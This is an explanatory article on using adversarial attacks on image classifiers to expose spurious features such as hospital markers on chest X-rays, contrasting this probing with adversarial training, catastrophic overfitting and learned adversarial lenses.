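# Adversarial attacks as a probe for unreliable features in a dataset, and how this differs from adversarial training as a defence

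## Shortcuts, non-robust features and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a search for a limited change to an input that makes a machine-learning model's output wrong. Researchers run such attacks for two purposes. In attack-based probing, they use them to learn which patterns a model has taken from its training dataset, including unreliable ones. In adversarial training, they train the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that it resists attacks. Both uses draw on the same ideas about what a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from its data.

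Medical imaging supplies a well-documented case of a classifier picking up the wrong thing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was far more common in one collection than in the other: 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried the label, against 1.2% of NIH's. The images also looked slightly different. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and its appearance varied by site. A network that recognises the hospital from its markers can therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using the lungs at all. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks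 a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.)

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images, from patients who were not in the training data, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The held-out test missed the problem because its images came from the same two hospitals, with the same markers and the same gap in disease rates. A rule based on the hospital works as well on such images as it did in training, so the AUC does not show whether the network used that rule or one based on the lungs. Splitting the test set by hospital gives a hint, because the AUC falls to 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. Both are well below the pooled figure because knowing the hospital does not help when all the images come from the same one.

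Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

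Parts of the image other than the token also revealed the hospital. A separate network could identify it for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images, and on NIH images most regions of the picture were enough on their own. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested markers more directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the predicted odds of disease moved significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Newer networks also have this weakness. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces it to a single component that responds to annotation text in the corners of X-rays, across two datasets and three architectures.

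### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A feature is a pattern in the input that a model can use to predict the label. A core feature is part of what the label means. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of an otter's fur. A spurious feature predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of its meaning, such as the hospital's metal token for pneumonia.

Which features are spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. If the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, water in the background is spurious; if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is core and the bird's body is spurious. Images and labels alone don't determine which task is intended, so someone has to state what the labels mean. The survey also distinguishes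 correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds really do spend more time on water) from correlations introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection can remove the signature, but it can't change the real-world association between waterbirds and water.

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model relies on because it is easy to learn. A dataset can contain such a feature without a particular model relying on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term, using "shortcut learning" to cover problems previously known by names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face). In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In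 every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores very well on new images with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the positions change, because it has learned location instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. This definition is practical, but it misses some cases. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for classifiers of that condition. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, a model that detects drains may pass a test at a new hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point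 about a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks detect equally well at new sites. Defining "spurious" by the meaning of the label covers these cases too.

Formal definitions of spurious features differ on whether these features add information about the label during training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, assume instead that spurious features add nothing once the core features are known, even in training. On that assumption, an ideal learner has no reason to use them, so any reliance on them needs another explanation. The pneumonia data seem to fit the first definition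 better, since the hospital's identity raised the network's score far above what it achieved within either hospital.

Real learners may take a shortcut even when core features are available, for several reasons. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. The spurious feature may be simpler to compute. It may also be less noisy, as with a metal token that looks much the same on every patient, while the appearance of pneumonia varies.

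### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A different classification of features ignores meaning and asks how a feature behaves under attack. It comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. One such function might score how furry an image is. Writing E for the average over the data distribution, the definitions are:

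- f is **useful** if E[y·f(x)] > 0, so that the feature tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1.
- f is **robustly useful** if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0, where δ is a change to the input. The correlation has to survive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each input separately.
- f is **non-robust** if it is useful but not robustly useful.

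A small example illustrates the second condition. Let f be the brightness of one pixel minus its average, left unscaled for simplicity, and suppose that E[y·f(x)] = a. If the attacker can shift any pixel by up to ε, the worst shift moves this one by ε in the direction opposite to the label, which lowers the expectation to a − ε. The feature is robustly useful when a is larger than ε and non-robust when a is smaller. A feature that is robust for one value of ε can therefore be non-robust for a larger one.

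Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features. Any useful feature lowers the loss, so the model learns to use it. Ilyas and colleagues found experimentally that standard image datasets contain many useful but non-robust features. They did not claim that every successful attack exploits one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one set of model weights and correspond to no pattern in the data.

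Being spurious and being non-robust are independent properties. The first depends on what the label means, the second on what a small change can do to the feature's value. All four combinations occur:

| | Robust to a small attack | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | The overall shape of a dog | Fine detail in a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers |
| **Spurious** | Water behind a waterbird; a chest drain on an X-ray | Faint traces of one hospital's image compression |

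People tend to doubt the top right cell because non-robust features are often described as meaningless noise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on data in which only non-robust features predicted the label, then measured its accuracy on images in which only robust features did. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have scored 10%, the same as guessing. It scored between 21% and 39%, which suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that people recognise. The bottom left cell matters just as much. Moayeri and colleagues note that earlier work had traced vulnerability to attack to spurious correlations, whereas a background can be both spurious and hard to attack.

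The table simplifies in one respect, because robustness is a property of the function a model computes rather than of the object in the picture. A network might detect a large, plainly visible token through a combination of pixel values that small changes can disrupt. Its token feature would then be non-robust, even though the token itself is hard to hide.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

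Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss L, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. The training algorithm does this by computing a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters θ. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A positive number means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative number means that darkening it does. The size of the number shows how strongly the loss responds.

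The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the input gradient ∇ₓL, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known demonstration of this attack, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, changed an image network's prediction.

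Such a small change works because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with ε = 1/255 and all weights of size 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the output by about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using ε = 0.25, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A human would not recognise the perturbation as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7, so an attack may not directly show which features a model uses.

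For a deep network, a single step is only an approximation, since the gradient changes as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step and keeps the result within the budget:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
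2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Take a small step of size α in the direction of its sign.
4. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, project it back to the nearest allowed point. With a per-pixel limit, this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The end points were far apart, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. A probe can therefore find many different perturbations that do about equal damage,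 and any one of them shows only part of what the model is sensitive to.

Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t. It reverses the sign of the step to reduce the loss for t, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). With only two labels, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, both attacks have the same goal. With a thousand labels, the targeted attack is harder to achieve, but it shows more specifically which features lead the model to predict t.

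### Norms, budgets and threat models

A threat model states the limits on an attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see every parameter, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and see outputs. Researchers who probe their own model have white-box access. Capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by some norm. The budget is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, so a changed prediction must be a mistake.

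The norms measure size in different ways. Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

- The **ℓ1 norm** adds up the sizes of all the changes. A budget of 3 allows the attacker to turn three pixels from black to white, or to shift all 50,176 pixels by about 0.015 of a brightness level each.
- The **ℓ2 norm** is ordinary straight-line distance. A budget of 3 pays for nine pixels turned from black to white, or for about 3.4 levels on every pixel.
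- The **ℓ∞ norm** counts only the largest single change. A budget of 8/255 permits eight levels on every pixel at once.

Moayeri and colleagues point out that under ℓ1 and ℓ2 constraints, an attacker who perturbs a second feature can perturb the first one less. There is no such trade-off under an ℓ∞ constraint.

None of these norms matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this limitation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but still used them. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

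When an attack is used as a probe, its budget also determines which features it can reach. Suppose a hospital's token is a white patch of 200 pixels on a black background. Erasing it takes an ℓ1 budget of 200, an ℓ2 budget of about 14, or an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which is the whole brightness range. An attack that can change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels leaves the token visible. Such an attack can expose the model's reliance on the token only if small changes disrupt the model's detection of it. A model that detects the token reliably can withstand the attack and still use the token to diagnose pneumonia.

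## What the probe and the defence share and where they part

Attack-based probing and adversarial training run the same search for a damaging change, but they use the result differently. The defence has a standard mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss on the data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the loss on the worst allowed version of that example, which nests one optimisation inside another:

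min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the threat model, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. The inner maximisation is an adversarial attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the attacked inputs. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no change in S can fool the model on typical data, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the guarantee depends on the strength of the attack that approximates it.

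*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces how adversarial training developed. Early versions mixed attacked images with clean ones, and models trained with the one-step FGSM attack still failed against iterative attacks. Later versions used only attacked images, and the one built on PGD became the standard.

### One step of adversarial training

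For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels and gave the attack seven steps of 2 levels each. A single training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Hold θ fixed. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run seven PGD steps from there.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to θ.
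4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

The perturbations are useful only once, because they target parameters that step 4 has just changed. Each batch requires eight gradient computations (seven for the attack and one for the update), whereas ordinary training requires one.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on θ. For smooth functions, this is justified by Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. The network also has to be large enough. When they trained small networks against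 PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked for the same networks.

### The same search as a probe

A probe stops after the inner search, and the researcher keeps the perturbations that adversarial training throws away.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) writes the search in a general form with two exchangeable parts, a quantity to minimise and a set of allowed changes. Minimising the size of the change gives the smallest change that alters the prediction, and so measures each example's distance from the model's decision boundary. Minimising the negative of the loss, with size limited to ε, gives the most damaging change within that limit. For the allowed changes, the paper mostly drops the usual rule that an attacked image must stay within the valid brightness range, because that rule exists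 mainly for security. A researcher who suspects the metal token on an X-ray could restrict the attack to the corners of the image. A defender has less freedom, since the allowed set has to cover the attacks that the model is supposed to resist.

The perturbations still need interpretation, and a single one often looks like noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations that several networks produce for the same image can bring out recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) instead uses an image-generating network to produce alterations that people can describe, and proposes them as a debugging tool. Comparing perturbations across images also helps. If those for many pneumonia images concentrate on the same corner, the cause is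 more likely to be a pattern in the dataset than a quirk of one image.

| | Attack-based probing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Learn which features a model takes from its dataset | Make the model resist attacks |
| **Constraint on the change** | Chosen to suit a suspicion, and free to vary between runs | The threat model that the defence has to cover |
| **What is kept** | The perturbations, with their examples and the changes in output | The updated parameters |
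| **What is measured** | Which patterns the perturbations alter, and how far each alteration lowers accuracy | Robust accuracy, alongside clean accuracy |
| **What counts as success** | The attack leads to a pattern that a separate test confirms to be unreliable | Strong attacks within the threat model fail |

A defence is meant to make attacks fail, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed a better perturbation. For a probe, even a perfect search that finds nothing does not show that the dataset is free of unreliable features, since changing a spurious feature such as the hospital's token may require a larger perturbation than the budget allows.

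### A worked example with three features

Suppose a model has to separate two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using three numbers computed from each image. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ budget).

- **Feature A** is the overall shape of the object. It averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Feature B** is a faint texture. It averages +0.3 and −0.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.
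- **Feature C** is the background. It is worth +5 or −5 and matches the label in 95% of images.

For A and B, accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the class average from zero. With average m and standard deviation s, clean accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The attack moves the average 0.5 towards the wrong side, so attacked accuracy is Φ((m − 0.5)/s). This reduces the gap from 2 standard deviations to 1.5 for A and from 3 to −2 for B, so the texture now points to the wrong class almost every time.

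| Features used | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 97.7% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| B alone | 99.9% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| C alone | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| A and B, weights 2 and 30 | 99.98% | about 20% | 99.98% |

The last row is the best linear combination of A and B when their noise is independent. Each weight is the feature's average divided by its variance, which gives 2/1 = 2 for A and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for B. The combined score averages 2 × 2 + 30 × 0.3 = 13, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. As in any linear model, the attack's effects add up, so it lowers the average score by 0.5 × (2 + 30) = 16, from 13 to −3.

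B accounts for 15 of those 16 points, but a researcher cannot tell this from the perturbation alone, because the attack moves both features by exactly 0.5. To find the cause, the researcher has to apply the perturbation to each feature separately. Changing only A leaves accuracy at 99.96%, while changing only B lowers it to 29%, so the researcher can identify B as non-robust.

Adversarial training removes B from the model. Under attack, B's average falls from 0.3 to −0.2, so any positive weight on it lowers the attacked score and adds noise. The best robust combination of A and B therefore gives B a weight of zero, which leaves the accuracy of A alone, 97.7% on clean inputs and 93.3% under attack. Outside an attack, the model is better off without B if B is a trace of one hospital's image compression, but it loses a core feature if B is the texture of an animal's fur. Neither the attack nor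 the training procedure distinguishes between these cases.

Both methods miss C. The attack can move the background only from 5 to 4.5, which changes no predictions, so a model that relies on the background alone looks perfectly stable even though it is right half the time on random backgrounds. A larger budget is not a good remedy, because once the attacker can change each number by 5, enough to cancel the background, the accuracy of A alone falls to about 0.1% and the attack no longer separates the core feature from the spurious one. A threat model that changes only the background would separate them.

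The training objective rewards using C. Suppose a rule adds a fixed amount to A when the background points to +1 and subtracts the same amount when it points to −1. With the best amount, about 0.98, accuracy under attack rises from 93.3% to 97.9%. On random backgrounds, the same rule has a clean accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 97.7% for A alone.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for a family of datasets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and the other features are individually weak but very accurate when averaged. Ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy, but less than 1% under an attack twice as large as the weak features' average. Adversarial training gives accuracy p with or without the attack, the same as using the strong feature alone. The proof doesn't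 require that feature to be core. If it were a background that matched the label 95% of the time, the theorem would still hold, and the robust classifier would rely entirely on the background.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that, for losses linear in the features, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features. It raises the question of how to find useful but non-robust features and replace them without losing accuracy. A probe helps find them. Adversarial training suppresses them without identifying them, and can replace them only with whatever robust features the data contain, including C.

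### One-step and repeated attacks

The search for an adversarial example can use one gradient step or many, and the number of steps affects the measured result. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways. Its accuracy was 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Extra steps add little computation when probing a finished model, because the probe attacks each example only once or a few times, but in adversarial training every extra step adds a gradient computation to every batch.

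Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured how much training time a one-step attack could save. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training against seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy. Training against FGSM took about 12 minutes, but its robust accuracy depended on the attack's starting point and step size. It was 0.00% when each attack started from the clean image and 44.0% when each started from a random point within ε of it. With random starts, a step of 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%.

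Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, the model abruptly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. When Pan repeated the training and saved the model every 25 batches, the drop took only 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose during it.

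The cause is that FGSM assumes the loss keeps rising in a straight line along the gradient. The loss surface can instead curve, so that the loss is high a short distance from the image and low again where the full step lands. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by attacking a collapsed model, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. The model's accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. Accuracy under the training attack can also exceed clean accuracy, because the network has fitted the attacked points better than the originals.

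A random start varies where the step lands, but it does not always prevent the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it failed at larger values of ε. Newer methods detect the collapse or reverse it. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients at the start and end of the attack, which takes almost no extra computation during training. In their example, the two began to diverge about 50 batches before robust accuracy visibly fell. Pan keeps a running average of the network's weights and resets the network to it whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. Combined with a modified training loss, this gave 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10,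 against 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. A run took about an hour, roughly half the time of PGD training. None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, though four is too few to show that collapse is rare.

### Causing the collapse by changing the data

The bent loss surface explains how FGSM fails, but not why training produces such a surface. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the dataset. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

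x̃ = x + β·v(y)

Each pattern v(y) consists of broad light and dark areas, and β sets how many brightness levels the pattern adds or removes at each pixel. The pattern identifies the class perfectly and is easy to learn. How well it withstands an attack depends on β relative to ε.

They then trained networks with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the original images cause no collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, robust accuracy was about the same as on the original data. When β was much larger, robust accuracy was high, because the patterns alone were enough to classify the images under attack. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero. The patterns were then very useful on clean images, but too weak to resist the attack without the original image content.

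To see which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on three sets of images: originals without patterns, images with the correct patterns, and images with patterns from the wrong classes. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content, while an ordinarily trained network used only the patterns. The FGSM-trained network began like the PGD-trained one, but it collapsed around epoch 8 and then behaved like the ordinary one. Once the attack had stopped working, training no longer penalised the network for relying on the easy feature.

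A control experiment suggests that the collapse comes from having to combine two kinds of feature. The researchers removed everything in the original images that overlapped with the added patterns, so that the two no longer interfered. After that, no combination of β and ε that they tried caused a collapse, and the loss surface stayed much flatter. On ordinary CIFAR-10, without added patterns, FGSM training at ε = 8/255 ended at 0.0% robust accuracy. After they filtered out the fine detail, it reached 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same filtered images. At ε = 16/255 the filter did not help, so fine detail is not the only cause.

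Other explanations focus on changes inside the network. Pan describes the collapse as the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. Between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, that loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. These accounts are compatible with a cause in the data, since they describe what happens in the network once the collapse begins. The injection experiment has the advantage of producing the collapse on demand by changing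 one property of the dataset, although the patterns it injects are artificial.

The collapse also makes a probe unreliable. Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations in the injection experiment visibly resembled the added patterns, so a researcher could have used them to discover what the network had learned. Afterwards they looked like noise, even though the network now relied on the patterns almost exclusively. Weak repeated attacks can also mislead. In Pan's run, accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the model. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found collapsed networks whose weakness even PGD missed and only AutoAttack, a suite of several different attacks, revealed. Anyone who probes a model trained with one-step attacks should first check it with such a suite, because noisy perturbations from a weak attack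 do not rule out an unreliable feature.

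## Running the probe during training with an adversarial lens

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each image. An adversarial lens is a small neural network that takes in any image from the dataset and returns a slightly altered copy. It trains alongside the main model to make that model fail on the altered copies. Because the same network has to handle every image, training favours alterations that work on many of them, such as covering up watermarks.

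*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) developed the method for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on labels that a computer generates from the images themselves. Such a training exercise is called a pretext task. In one pretext task, Rotation, the network receives each photograph in four orientations and has to predict the orientation of each copy. This is meant to make the network learn about heads, feet and other parts of objects, so that a simple classifier can later use its internal representation for more useful tasks, called downstream tasks.

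Pretext tasks are prone to shortcuts. The text in a watermark reveals which way up a photograph is, and a network can use the almost invisible colour fringes left by camera optics to work out which part of a photograph a patch came from. Researchers had dealt with such shortcuts one at a time, for example by dropping colour channels at random. Minderer and colleagues wanted to remove them automatically. They assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an adversary to disrupt.

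### How the lens trains

Call the main network F and the lens G. One training step runs as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images x through the lens to get altered images G(x).
2. Give F both the altered images and the originals, with the same labels y.
3. Adjust F to reduce its loss on the task.
4. Adjust G to reduce a different loss, which falls as F does worse on the altered images and rises with the size of the alterations.

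The loss in step 4 is

L_lens = L_adv + λ·L_rec

L_rec, the reconstruction loss, is the sum of the squared pixel differences between x and G(x). L_adv has two versions. The full version is F's loss on the altered images with the sign reversed, and it works for any task. The least-likely version works only for tasks with classes. It trains the lens to make F predict the class to which F currently assigns the lowest probability for the altered image, which amounts to a targeted attack. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the full version can fall without limit as F becomes more confidently wrong.

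The number λ sets how heavily the training objective penalises a lens for changing an image. The limit ε in an FGSM or PGD attack is the same for every image, but a lens keeps altering an image for as long as each further unit of squared change raises F's loss by more than λ. It can therefore change an image with a watermark a great deal and leave the next one almost untouched. The hospital's token of 200 white pixels on black survives an attack limited to eight brightness levels. A lens incurs a penalty of 200λ for erasing it, and will do so if F relies on the token heavily enough. Darkening an entire greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.3 would incur a penalty of about 4,500λ, so the penalty discourages strong changes over a wide area.

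Minderer and colleagues describe λ as the most important setting. Its best value depends mainly on the scale of F's loss, but also on the dataset and any preprocessing. They estimated its rough size for each task, then tried five values around that estimate.

Their lens is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid and expands it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail across. It has 3.87 million parameters, against 23.51 million in F. The U-Net's output is added to the original image, so a lens with all its weights at zero changes nothing, and any alteration comes from training rather than from a failure to copy the image. What the lens can remove also depends on its size and on how much of the image it processes at once. A network that processes only a few pixels at a time can smooth out colour fringes but cannot recognise a dog's head.

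F also receives the original images, for two reasons. Altered images differ systematically from real ones, so a network trained only on altered images might do badly on real ones. The downstream task is also still unknown, and it might need features that the lens removes, such as watermarks if the task is to detect them. Minderer and colleagues therefore ran each downstream image through F twice, with and without the lens, and joined the two sets of features. To keep the comparison fair, they gave models without a lens two copies of their features.

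They also compared the lens with ordinary adversarial training using FGSM rather than PGD, which they considered too computationally demanding. Training took about the same amount of computation with either method, but a trained lens needs only one pass through a small network, while FGSM needs the labels, the loss and a forward and backward pass through F for every image. FGSM also computes each perturbation from scratch, whereas the lens learns from all the images.

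### What the lens did for accuracy

For the first test, the researchers planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10, adding orientation cues that made the Rotation task trivial. One version had a small arrow in a corner, and the other had shifted colour channels, which left fringes all over the image. After training a network on Rotation, they froze it and measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the ten classes from the network's features.

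Without a planted shortcut, accuracy was 81.8%. The arrow reduced it to 17.8%, and the lens brought it back to 76.8%. The fringes reduced it to 19.3%, and the lens brought it back to 73.5%. The altered images showed that the lens had removed both shortcuts. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew which shortcuts they had planted, but an arrow that solves the whole task is among the easiest shortcuts for a lens to find.

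To study natural shortcuts, they trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using Rotation and three other pretext tasks. In Exemplar, the network matches differently altered copies of the same image. In relative patch location, it predicts where one patch lies relative to another, and in Jigsaw it works out the order of nine shuffled patches. The table gives downstream accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on Places205, a set of scenes such as kitchens and airfields.

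| Pretext task | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no attack | Places205, FGSM | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 42.4 |
| Relative patch location | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

The lens improved on the plain model in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Its lead over FGSM on ImageNet was sometimes tiny, but on Places205 FGSM made two of the four models worse. The figures are for the best of five λ values for the lens and five strengths for FGSM. The plain model had no equivalent setting to tune, so selection may account for a little of the gain. Joining the two sets of features does not account for the gain, since the lens still added 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet with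 features from the altered images alone.

The lens did not help SimCLR, a self-supervised method that appeared at about the same time. SimCLR trains a network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of an image, and its designers had already chosen those alterations with care. Its ImageNet accuracy in the same kind of test was 68.9% without the lens. With the lens, accuracy was lower at every value of λ, and lowest where λ allowed the largest changes. Judging by the images, this is because the lens mostly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much like the colour changes and blurring that SimCLR already applies. When Minderer and colleagues switched those two steps off, the lens improved the weakened SimCLR's accuracy, but not beyond the original's.

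The SimCLR result also depends on the downstream task. The lens raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29% to over 40% on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It also raised the average score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks from 48.8 to 51.5. Almost all of that gain came from tasks outside ordinary photography. The score on natural images fell slightly, from 51.1 to 50.0, which suggests that texture helps to classify photographs, though it may be a shortcut for some other purposes.

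### Reading the output

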